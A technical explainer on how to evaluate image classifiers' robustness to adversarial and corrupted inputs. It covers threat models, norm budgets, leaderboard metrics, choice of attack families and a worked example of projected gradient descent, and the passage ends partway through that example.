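# Robustness evaluation protocols for image classifiers: choosing attack types, layer sets and summary metrics

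## What a robustness evaluation measures

A robustness evaluation of an image classifier measures how often the classifier still labels images correctly after they have been altered. The alteration may come from an adversary who chooses it to cause a mistake, or from ordinary causes such as blur, sensor noise or heavy compression. Researchers usually report the result as a single percentage beside the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, and public leaderboards rank classifiers by that percentage.

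Some people run these evaluations because they expect a real attacker, such as someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter. Others want to know how badly a system can fail, which random trials measure poorly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A deliberate search is much more likely to find it.

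### The classifier and its errors

A classifier $f$ receives an image as a list of numbers $x$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, because each pixel has a brightness value for red, green and blue. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software commonly divides it by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit, $\arg\max_c f_c(x)$.

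Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, which gives cat a probability of about 87%. The loss measures how poorly the scores fit the true label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability, so here the loss is 0.14. An attacker changes the image's pixels to raise the loss, without changing the weights that training adjusted to lower it. If the altered picture gets the logits 2.5, 3 and 0, the loss rises to 1.00 and the prediction changes to "dog".

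A higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. With ten classes, a classifier can correctly label an image as a cat while giving that class a probability of only 20%, which is a loss of 1.61, as long as every other class has a lower probability. An evaluation of accuracy counts wrong answers, but most attacks try to increase the loss because it changes smoothly, unlike the number of errors.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a particular wrong class, such as "ship".

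### What the attacker may do and know

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make to an image and what the attacker knows about the classifier. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without one. Every classifier fails if the attacker may change the image without limit, for example by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

Most evaluations limit the change by its size. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes, so that the altered image is $x+\delta$. A norm condenses $\delta$ into one number, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest value of that number the evaluator allows. Four norms are common:

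- $\ell_0$ counts the values that change: the attacker may repaint a few pixels in any colour and must leave the rest alone.
- $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute sizes of the changes: the attacker has a total amount of brightness to spend, on a few pixels or on many.
- $\ell_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance: the attacker can tint the whole image faintly, but pays heavily for any large change to one spot.
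- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change: the attacker may shift every value in the image at once, none of them by more than $\varepsilon$.

None of the four norms measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Shifting a finely textured image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet the change can be large in all four. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is highly limited but defend it, arguing that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This is an unproven judgement, and even if it is right, a good score under a norm does not show that a classifier will withstand attackers outside that threat model.

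A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides black-box attackers, who lack this knowledge, into three groups: those who receive the output probabilities, those who receive only the predicted label, and those who have only the training data and must build a substitute classifier to attack. Evaluations usually assume white-box access because a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. A white-box attacker can also do anything a black-box attacker can, so a classifier that withstands every white-box attacker withstands the black-box ones too.

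### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Its ideal value, which assumes a perfect attacker, is an average over images of a worst case over allowed changes. For $N$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

$$
\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{1}\!\left[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right],
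$$

where $x_i+\delta$ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum drops to 0 as soon as a single allowed $\delta$ causes an error, however many others are harmless. Tests with common corruptions have no such minimum: the evaluator applies fixed kinds of blur or noise and averages the accuracy over them.

The sum runs over all test images, including those the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Since $\delta=0$ is always allowed, these images count as failures, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Some authors instead report the attack success rate, which Dong and colleagues calculate for untargeted attacks by dividing by the number of initially correct images only. This rate is easy to confuse with the failure rate over all images. A classifier with 93.68% clean and 73.71%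 robust accuracy fails on 26.29% of all images, but the attack's success rate is (93.68 − 73.71) / 93.68, or 21.3%.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can compute the minimum in that formula exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in their paper on the RobustBench leaderboard that for norm-bounded changes the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. So evaluators run an attack, a search procedure that returns one candidate $\delta$ per image, and check whether the classifier misclassifies the changed image.

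If the attack finds a perturbation within the budget that causes a misclassification, an error exists. If it finds none, an error may still exist that the search missed from its starting point and in its number of steps. In the formula, the bracket evaluated at the attack's $\delta$ is, for each image, at least as large as its minimum over all $\delta$ in the budget. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the bound loose.

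In April 2026, the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 included a classifier with an add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The classifier's accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks. An attack better suited to the add-on lowered this to 73.10%, which means AutoAttack had missed existing errors on 218 of the 10,000 test images. The same network without the add-on scores 73.71%, so MeanSparse gains 1.57 points by the first figure but loses 0.61 by the second. The 73.10% and 73.71% figures are also upper bounds, and either could fall again. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks classifiers by their AutoAttack accuracy and still lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust, at 75.28%.

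Later evaluations commonly lower a classifier's reported robust accuracy by two or three points. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) lists a CIFAR-10 classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 62.5%, which the best later evaluation lowered to 59.5%. Croce and colleagues describe a network with a much larger gap. Its developers reported 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and one of AutoAttack's components reduced it to 7.40% when restarted 30 times instead of once. Gradient masking, in which gradients mislead the attack, often causes such inflated scores.

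Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *CTBENCH* (2024) describes a verifier as computing an upper bound on how far each wrong class's logit can rise above the correct class's logit within the perturbation budget. If this bound is negative for every wrong class, no perturbation within the budget can cause a misclassification. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are correctly classified and have such a proof. It is often far below robust accuracy, especially when the model wasn't trained for certification.

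### The minimum distance and the robustness curve

Instead of asking whether an error exists within a fixed budget, an evaluator can ask how far away the nearest error is. The minimum distance of an image is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong:

$$
d^\star(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta)\neq y .
$$

For an image the classifier already gets wrong, $d^\star(x)=0$. Any other image survives a budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when its nearest error lies beyond it, that is, when $d^\star(x)>\varepsilon$. Counting the survivors gives the robustness curve, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define in this way:

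$$
\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[d^\star(x_i)>\varepsilon\right].
$$

The curve shows the same robust accuracy as before, as a function of the budget $\varepsilon$. For example, five images might have minimum $\ell_\infty$ distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, in steps of 1/255. At $\varepsilon=0$, four of the five are classified correctly, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy, 80%. It has fallen to 60% by 4/255 and 40% by 8/255, and it reaches zero at 14/255. It can never rise, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

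A minimum-norm attack searches for this smallest change, and the distance it returns is always at least the true distance. Suppose the true distance for the third image is 5 steps, but the attack finds an error only at 9. The measured curve then shows 60% accuracy at 8/255 instead of 40%, but its value at 4/255 is still correct, so a flaw in an attack can affect the results at some budgets and not others. A fixed-budget attack can also trace the curve if the search is repeated on each image at larger and smaller budgets to narrow down the smallest one that succeeds.

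Accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can be bounded without an experiment. Carlini and colleagues observe that an attacker with this budget can turn any image into the same uniform grey, since every value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, so with ten equally frequent classes its accuracy is at most 10%. A reported curve that stays above 10% at this budget is evidence of a broken attack. Evaluators sometimes condense the curve into an area or an average distance, but most published tables report accuracy at a single $\varepsilon$.

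### The customary datasets and budgets

Most evaluations use labelled images from the CIFAR datasets or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, with 10,000 images for testing, and CIFAR-100 has the same format but a hundred classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs. Croce and colleagues test on a fixed random sample of 5,000 of its 50,000 validation images, because running strong attacks on all of them would take too much computation. Bunzel gives averages for 186 classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard. These classifiers were produced by adversarial training, in which developers attack images during training and teach the network to classify the altered images correctly.

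| Dataset | Norm and budget | Classifiers | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Croce and colleagues explain the customary budget by the requirement that the true label stay the same, so a picture of a cat must still show a cat after any permitted change. Work on certified robustness often adds a smaller budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, uses both 2/255 and 8/255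 on CIFAR-10.

The $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 steps each, or a single value by half the full range. Shifting every value by 8 steps produces an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times this budget. The two CIFAR-10 rows therefore describe different attackers, and the higher robust accuracy in the second row is little evidence of which classifiers are better.

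A budget also needs a stated input scale. *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) points out that some networks take inputs from −1 to 1, or even from −3 to 3, instead of 0 to 1, and that many papers measure the change after this conversion. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight steps of the stored image on the 0 to 1 scale, but only four on the −1 to 1 scale.

### One image on its way into the percentage

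The cat photograph from earlier counts only if the evaluator's sample of test images includes it (1). The evaluator then chooses how to resize the image and the numerical scale on which $\varepsilon$ applies (2). The classifier labels the unmodified image "cat", which adds to clean accuracy. If it had labeled the image "dog", the image would count as an error before any attack.

The evaluator then specifies the threat model, which covers the kind of change and its norm, here $\ell_\infty$ (3), the budget, here 8/255 (4), and the attacker's knowledge and aim, here white-box and any wrong class (5). The evaluator also picks an attack and decides how long it may run (6). After ten steps, the logits might be 3.1 for cat and 2.8 for dog, and an evaluator who stops there records the image as robust. After a hundred steps, the logits might be 2.5 for cat and 3 for dog, so the same image counts as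 a failure even though the classifier and budget haven't changed.

The evaluator must also decide what counts as an error (7). Attacks usually return fractional brightness values, which this kind of image file cannot store, and rounding them to whole steps may remove the classifier's narrow preference for "dog" over "cat". The evaluator could also measure the damage at a layer inside the network instead of at the final answer (8). If the attack starts from a random point, repeated runs may end differently, so the evaluator must decide whether one success in five runs counts as a full error or a fifth of one (9). Under the usual rule, each image scores 0 or 1, and on CIFAR-10 one image changes the reported percentage by 0.01 points. An evaluator who wants the whole curve of accuracy against distance instead records the distance at which the classifier's answer changed from "cat" to "dog" (10).

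The evaluator's choices, in the order in which the cat met them:

1. the test images
2. the preprocessing and the input scale
3. the kind of change and the norm
4. the perturbation budget
5. the attacker's knowledge and aim
6. the attacks and their running time
7. the test for an error, including rounding
8. the layer at which to read the damage
9. the number of runs and the rule for combining them
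10. the summary: one point, the whole curve, or a figure derived from it

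## Choosing which kinds of attack to test

An evaluator testing an upload filter can start by asking what might happen to a picture before it reaches the classifier. A user could edit single pixels, rotate the picture, paste a sticker over one corner or apply a colour filter. A phone could blur the picture or compress it heavily without anyone intending harm. An attack family groups changes of one kind, so that a single number, such as the largest change in brightness or the angle of rotation, can limit them. The evaluator picks the families that fit the application and states which ones the test leaves out.

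A list that is too short makes a classifier look safer than it is. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain why with two sets of images. A real attacker can use any image that people would take for the original, a set called $S(x)$. Nobody can write $S(x)$ down, because it depends on human perception, so evaluators replace it with a set $B(x,\varepsilon)$ that a computer can check, such as all images within 8/255 of $x$. If $e(x')$ is 1 for a misclassified image and 0 otherwise, the replacement hides an error rate of

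$$
E_1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}e(x')-\max_{x'\in B(x_i,\varepsilon)}e(x')\right].
$$

Adding another attack family can reduce $E_1$ because it enlarges the set that the evaluator searches, whereas a stronger attack cannot because it still searches only $B$. Xia and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with two classes, in which the classifier makes no errors in $B$ but an attacker who may use all of $S$ can fool it on every image.

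### What each family can show

Attacks in the four norms change pixels' brightness without moving them. An $\ell_\infty$ attack tests whether small changes across the whole image can mislead the classifier, and an $\ell_0$ attack tests whether large changes to a few pixels can. A good score in any of these norms is little evidence that the classifier can handle rotated or cropped images.

Attacks in the $\ell_1$ norm can fool ordinary classifiers without the large, conspicuous changes to a few values for which they are known. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three $\ell_1$ attacks under tighter and tighter caps on the change to any single value. Across six ordinary classifiers, all 18 pairs of attack and classifier kept at least 95% of their success rate under some cap of 32/255 or tighter. On two transformers trained against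 $\ell_\infty$ changes, however, the APGD attack lost more than 5% of its success rate under every cap. Perhaps the training had made faint, spread-out changes harmless and left only concentrated ones effective. This explanation is uncertain, because another attack, SLIDE, tolerated caps of 64/255 and 4/255 on the same two networks. An evaluator who specifically wants to test sparse changes should use $\ell_0$.

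Rotations and shifts move the content of an image without changing its colours, and three numbers describe them: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. Trying every whole degree from −30 to 30 and every shift of up to three pixels either way takes 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 versions of each image, so the evaluator can cover nearly the whole family with a grid search. Other spatial attacks, such as StAdv, displace each pixel separately, which requires setting 2,048 numbers for a CIFAR image. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) consider rotations and hue shifts of the whole image weaker tests than attacks that optimise every pixel. Neither kind of spatial attack covers a new camera angle, because moving the pixels of a flat image does not reveal the far side of the object.

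A patch attack replaces one region of an image with any content and leaves the rest unchanged, as a printed sticker would. People notice the patch but still recognise the object beside it, so the test limits the patch's area and where it can be placed. Resistance to patches is not evidence of resistance to faint noise, which changes every pixel. Success with a patch pasted into an image file also does not show that a printed copy would work in changing light.

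Semantic attacks alter properties that people have words for, such as colour or lighting, and test whether a classifier depends on them too heavily. Whether the correct label changes depends on the class. A green cat is still a cat, but turning a ripe banana green may make it an unripe one. A related group of attacks permits any change that keeps a distance called LPIPS small. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to two pictures, and Dai and colleagues describe it as closer to human perception than the norms. It is still a computed estimate, and people may notice differences that it does not capture.

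Common corruptions are noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage that no attacker has chosen. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, contains ImageNet pictures corrupted in these ways at several severities. Everyone tests on the same altered pictures, and each picture needs only one forward pass. The test doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't inflate the score. But the score is an average, so a classifier can score well by handling 99 of 100 noisy versions of a photograph, even though an attacker would choose the one it gets wrong.

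### Setting a budget

No permitted change may alter an image's true label, so the direct way to check an attack's budget is to show people the altered images and lower the budget until they name the same classes as they did for the originals.

Evaluators can compute one upper limit on the budget $\varepsilon$ from the labelled test images, without human judges. Suppose that two test images with different labels are no more than $2\varepsilon$ apart in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. The image halfway between them is within $\varepsilon$ of both, and the classifier gives it only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two. No classifier can therefore be perfectly robust once the budget reaches half the smallest distance between differently labelled images. A smaller budget may still be too large, because people might disagree about how to label some of the perturbed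 images.

Xia and colleagues instead set their budgets by difficulty. They took a VGG-16 network without any defence and, for each kind of change on CIFAR-10, looked for the smallest budget that brought its accuracy below 1%. This gave six allowed sets:

| What the attacker changes | $\ell_\infty$ budget | $\ell_1$ budget | $\ell_2$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of pixels | 0.024 | 30.5 | 0.78 |
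| Position of pixels | 0.019 | 8.55 | 0.38 |

The six budgets give the attacker about equal power over this network, but another network, or a better attack on the same one, would produce different budgets. The procedure also doesn't include a check that the altered images still match their original labels. Xia and colleagues print a few altered images to show that they still look like the originals, but a few examples are weak evidence that the labels remain correct across 10,000 images.

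A budget that suits one classifier may be uninformative for another. At an $\ell_1$ budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on 96% of the images it had initially classified correctly, but a network trained against $\ell_1$ changes on only 9%. A larger budget would push the ordinary network's failure rate to nearly 100%, and a smaller one would rarely fool the trained network. They therefore keep shared reference budgets, 4 on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet, and give each adversarially trained network an additional budget of its own (12 for the $\ell_1$-trained network and 255 for a transformer on ImageNet). They interpret results at these additional budgets only within one network, because a failure rate of 30% at a budget of 12 and one of 20% at a budget of 4 do not show which network is more robust.

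### Why equal budgets are not equally difficult

The same $\varepsilon$ allows very different changes in different norms. On CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon=0.5$ allows no change in $\ell_0$, because $\ell_0$ counts whole values. In $\ell_1$ it allows one of the 3,072 values to change by half the brightness range. In $\ell_2$ it is the usual budget, and in $\ell_\infty$ it is large enough to turn every image into the same grey.

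No conversion factor removes the problem. For an image with $d$ values,

$$
\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\|\delta\|_1\;\le\;\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;d\,\|\delta\|_\infty .
$$

Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_1$ length of 96.4. An $\ell_1$ budget large enough to include this change would also let the attacker change 96 values from zero to full brightness. Because the sets of changes allowed under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ have different shapes, enlarging one set until it covers the other always includes changes that the other forbids.

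Image size also affects how much change a budget allows. Scionis and colleagues use reference budgets of 12 in $\ell_1$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, and 40 and 3.0 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over the image, the $\ell_2$ budgets allow similar changes: 2.3 brightness steps per value on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image. But the $\ell_1$ budget for CIFAR-10 is enough to change every value by one step, while the one for ImageNet is enough to change only 7% of the values by that much.

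CIFAR-10 has no standard $\ell_1$ budget. Shirian and colleagues use 4 as their reference, Scionis and colleagues use 12, and Xia and colleagues use 30.5. Some of the classifiers in MultiRobustBench were trained at 2000/255, or about 7.8. An $\ell_1$ robust accuracy is therefore almost meaningless unless the budget is reported with it.

### Rankings change from one norm to another

Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers separately in each of the four norms, using 1,000 test images. Their ranking compares the area under each classifier's robustness curve with the best that any of the 20 achieves on each image. These are the ranks of five classifiers, with the labels from the study:

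| Classifier | Trained against | Rank in $\ell_0$ | Rank in $\ell_1$ | Rank in $\ell_2$ | Rank in $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | $\ell_0$ | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C8 | $\ell_1$ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C11 | $\ell_2$ | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C6 | $\ell_\infty$ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C9 | $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The large differences in rank correspond to large differences in accuracy. At 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, C6 keeps 66.7% accuracy and C8 only 35.7%. At an $\ell_1$ budget of 12, C6 falls to 7.8% while C8 keeps 51.7%. A customer who chose C6 from an $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard would therefore have one of the worse classifiers in the group against attackers who change a few pixels strongly.

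Some ranks depend on using whole curves. In $\ell_2$, C8 ranks 3rd and C6 16th, but their accuracies at the usual budget of 0.5 are 62.2% and 62.7%, so their order in the table comes from other budgets. Similarly, two classifiers beat C6 at exactly 8/255, with 67.9% and 67.8%, although they lead by only about a dozen images out of 1,000.

C10 and C11 allow a cleaner comparison because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same developers. C11, trained against $\ell_2$ changes, ranks 5th in $\ell_0$, 2nd in $\ell_1$ and 1st in $\ell_2$, while C10, trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, ranks 19th, 16th and 13th. The order reverses in $\ell_\infty$, where C10 ranks 9th and C11 ranks 12th. This suggests that the training norm is a major cause of the reversals.

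The ten ImageNet classifiers in the study change rank less from one norm to another, and three of them are in the top four in every norm. But all ten were trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, so the group has no classifiers trained against other norms that could overtake those three. It is too early to conclude that the choice of norm matters less for larger images.

Xia and colleagues ran 660 attacks on an adversarially trained VGG-16 to measure how its robustness changes as more attacks are added. They counted an image as robust only if every attack so far had failed on it. The network's clean accuracy was 81.8%. One ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack reduced it to 62.3%, and all the $\ell_\infty$ attacks together reduced it to 56.5%. Adding the $\ell_1$ attacks reduced it to 3.5%. No single run up to that point had brought accuracy below 41.9%, but different runs fooled the network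 on different images. Adding the $\ell_2$ attacks made no further difference, and adding attacks that move pixels reduced accuracy to 0.9%. The average accuracy over all 660 runs was 69.2%, which hides this drop.

Part of the drop may come from their large $\ell_1$ budget of 30.5, but the budget doesn't explain all of it. Scionis and colleagues tested twelve CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, and none kept more than 15.4% accuracy at the smaller $\ell_1$ budget of 12.

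### MultiRobustBench

Most leaderboards test one norm at a time. Dai and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 leaderboard that tests 16 adversarially trained or otherwise defended classifiers against nine types of attack. It runs each type at 20 strengths, which makes 180 attack settings and 2,880 evaluations. The nine types are $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, StAdv, a pixel-by-pixel colour attack called ReColor, elastic distortion, two attacks that alter a picture's JPEG encoding, and attacks within an LPIPS limit. The leaderboard doesn't include patches or common corruptions.

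Raw accuracies across such different attacks would mostly reflect how hard each setting is. Dai and colleagues therefore divide the classifier's accuracy in each setting by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack. If the ResNet-18 scores 60% and the tested classifier 45%, the classifier gets 75 points for that setting. One leaderboard ranks classifiers by their average score over the 180 settings, and the other by their lowest score.

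The best average score is 67.76, and the best worst-case score is 3.30. Each score is divided by the specialist's accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, so a score of 3.30 means the classifier got at most 3.3% of the images right in its worst setting. Random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. The worst-case score depends on how strong the evaluator makes the strongest settings. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy corrects for some of this, because a very strong attack lowers that accuracy too.

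The top three classifiers on the worst-case leaderboard rank only 4th to 6th on the average leaderboard. The classifier with the second-best average, 65.44, was trained only against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5, with a million extra synthetic images, so a good average does not require training on many attack families.

Spatial attacks were the hardest to resist. No classifier averaged more than 38.48 against elastic distortion or 50.35 against StAdv. When Dai and colleagues trained networks against LPIPS attacks, the average score generally rose with more training while the worst-case score fell. Elastic distortion alone caused the fall, and the worst-case score improved for every other type of attack. An evaluator who had not tested elastic distortion would therefore have concluded that longer training helped against every attack. In the same experiments, smaller ResNets usually scored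 higher than larger ones, although earlier studies of a single norm had found that larger networks can do better.

The main practical obstacle is the computation needed to run 180 settings on large networks and full-size images. Because of it, Dai and colleagues confined the benchmark to CIFAR-10, and even there they used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the norms.

### The dispute over CIFAR-10 at 8/255

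The most widely reported robustness figure comes from CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that this test is unrealistically strong and that small images are a poor guide to larger ones. They attacked an undefended network, then trained a simple detector to recognise attacked images by their Fourier spectrum, which measures how much coarse and fine pattern an image contains. AutoAttack fooled the network on every CIFAR-10 image, but the better version of the detector caught all the altered images. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also fooled the network every time, and 53% and 43% of their images, respectively, escaped the same detector. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that an attack that software can filter out as easily as AutoAttack has little chance in practice.

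The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The detector also caught every CIFAR-10 picture from three simpler fixed-budget attacks, so the result is not peculiar to AutoAttack. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are minimum-norm attacks, which need only a tiny change to fool an undefended network. The experiment did not include adversarially trained networks, which are the ones people rank at 8/255 and which would force these two attacks to make larger and perhaps more detectable changes. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector. Easy detection also does not prove that the budget is too large for the label to survive, because a picture can have a suspicious spectrum and still clearly show a cat.

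The evidence on image resolution has a similar limit. The detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's adversarial images when ImageNet images were shrunk to 32 pixels a side, but only 4.3% at 64 pixels. This shows that detectability depends on resolution, but not whether the ranking of robust classifiers also depends on it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well-behaved, repeats the criticism and adds that AutoAttack pushes nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. The study therefore uses two weaker attacks, FGSM and PGD. These spread the scores out, but partly because they miss more adversarial examples on some networks than on others. Using AutoAttack with a smaller $\varepsilon$ would separate the networks while avoiding this problem.

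Croce and colleagues defend a fixed standard because the field had produced more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples without making clear which defences worked. With a shared dataset, budget and attack, they could rerun the evaluations and put more than 120 results on common leaderboards. They call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. The confusion over $\ell_1$ budgets shows what happens without an agreed standard. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is still the most useful single setting for comparing a new classifier with earlier ones. It provides only a small part of the evidence needed to decide whether an upload filter is safe, and the evaluator also needs to test full-size pictures and the changes that users can actually make.

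### Keeping some families out of training

Developers who use adversarial training often also test on attacked images to choose settings such as how long to train. The finished classifier may resist the attacks they used and few others. An evaluator can find out only by testing with attack families that were not used for training or for choosing settings.

Dai and colleagues define a knowledge set, which contains every attack that the developers used information about when they produced and selected the classifier. The set includes attacks used only for tuning. For example, if a developer never trains on rotated images but picks the best of 50 networks by their accuracy on rotated images, rotations are in the knowledge set. Testing only with attacks from the set measures how well the classifier handles what its developers prepared for, while adding other attacks also measures how far the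 protection extends.

How a model ranks against each kind of attack cannot be predicted from the kinds it was trained against. In the study by Scionis and colleagues, model C9 was trained against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but it ranks 15th in $\ell_\infty$ and 2nd in $\ell_0$, which was not part of its training.

Some evaluators object to testing classifiers on attacks they were not trained to resist. Croce and colleagues list this as a shortcoming of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, and their own leaderboards use the threat models that the submitted classifiers were trained for. The objection is fair when someone uses the result to declare a defence broken, since its developers may have claimed resistance only to $\ell_\infty$ changes. It is weaker when a buyer wants to know how the classifier will perform in use, where attackers may try other kinds of change. A report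 can serve both purposes by putting results for attacks the classifier was trained to resist and results for other attacks in separate columns.

A held-out family should also differ in kind from the training families. Dai and colleagues give the example of training with $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.50 and testing at 0.51, which is technically a new attack but should hardly change accuracy. Elastic distortion or recolouring would be a better choice for such a classifier. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) recommends corruption sets such as ImageNet-C to check whether a defence has merely adapted to certain attack patterns.

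Over time, public test sets become less useful for measuring robustness to unseen corruptions and attacks, because developers can train on the same corruptions or tune against the published attacks. The evaluator should therefore ask which families of corruptions and attacks the developers used, including for tuning, and run the held-out families only after the classifier is final. If the developers change the classifier in response to the result, those families are no longer held out, and the next test needs new ones.

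## How an iterative attack searches, and when to stop it

After choosing the kind of change and the budget, an evaluator needs a way to search the allowed set for errors. A grid search works for rotations and shifts but is impractical for changes to individual pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so trying only the lowest and highest allowed setting of each would require testing $2^{3072}$ images. Most white-box attacks start somewhere in the allowed set and take repeated steps that raise the loss. The evaluator chooses the loss, the step size and the number of steps, and these choices can change the reported robust accuracy by several points.

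### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most widely used attack of this kind. Despite its name, it climbs the loss. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget it works as follows:

1. Add a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each value of the image.
2. Run the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
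4. Project the result back into the allowed set: a value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original returns to that limit, and a value below 0 or above 1 returns to 0 or 1.
5. Go back to the second step until the chosen number of steps is used up.

In one line, with $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the projection,

$$
x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\right).
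$$

The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets every value move the full distance at once. Under $\ell_2$, each step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens any change longer than $\varepsilon$.

Take an image with two grey pixels, $a=0.50$ and $b=0.40$, and a classifier with the logits $3b+1.8$ for cat and $5a$ for dog. The image is a cat, and the classifier gets it right, by 3.0 to 2.5. Brightening $a$ raises the dog logit and darkening $b$ lowers the cat logit, so the gradient of the loss is positive for $a$ and negative for $b$. With $\varepsilon=0.10$ and $\alpha=0.08$, a run might go like this:

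| Point | $a$ | $b$ | Cat logit | Dog logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.47 |
| Random start | 0.47 | 0.44 | 3.12 | 2.35 | 0.38 |
| After step 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 2.88 | 2.75 | 0.63 |
| After step 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.70 | 3.00 | 0.85 |

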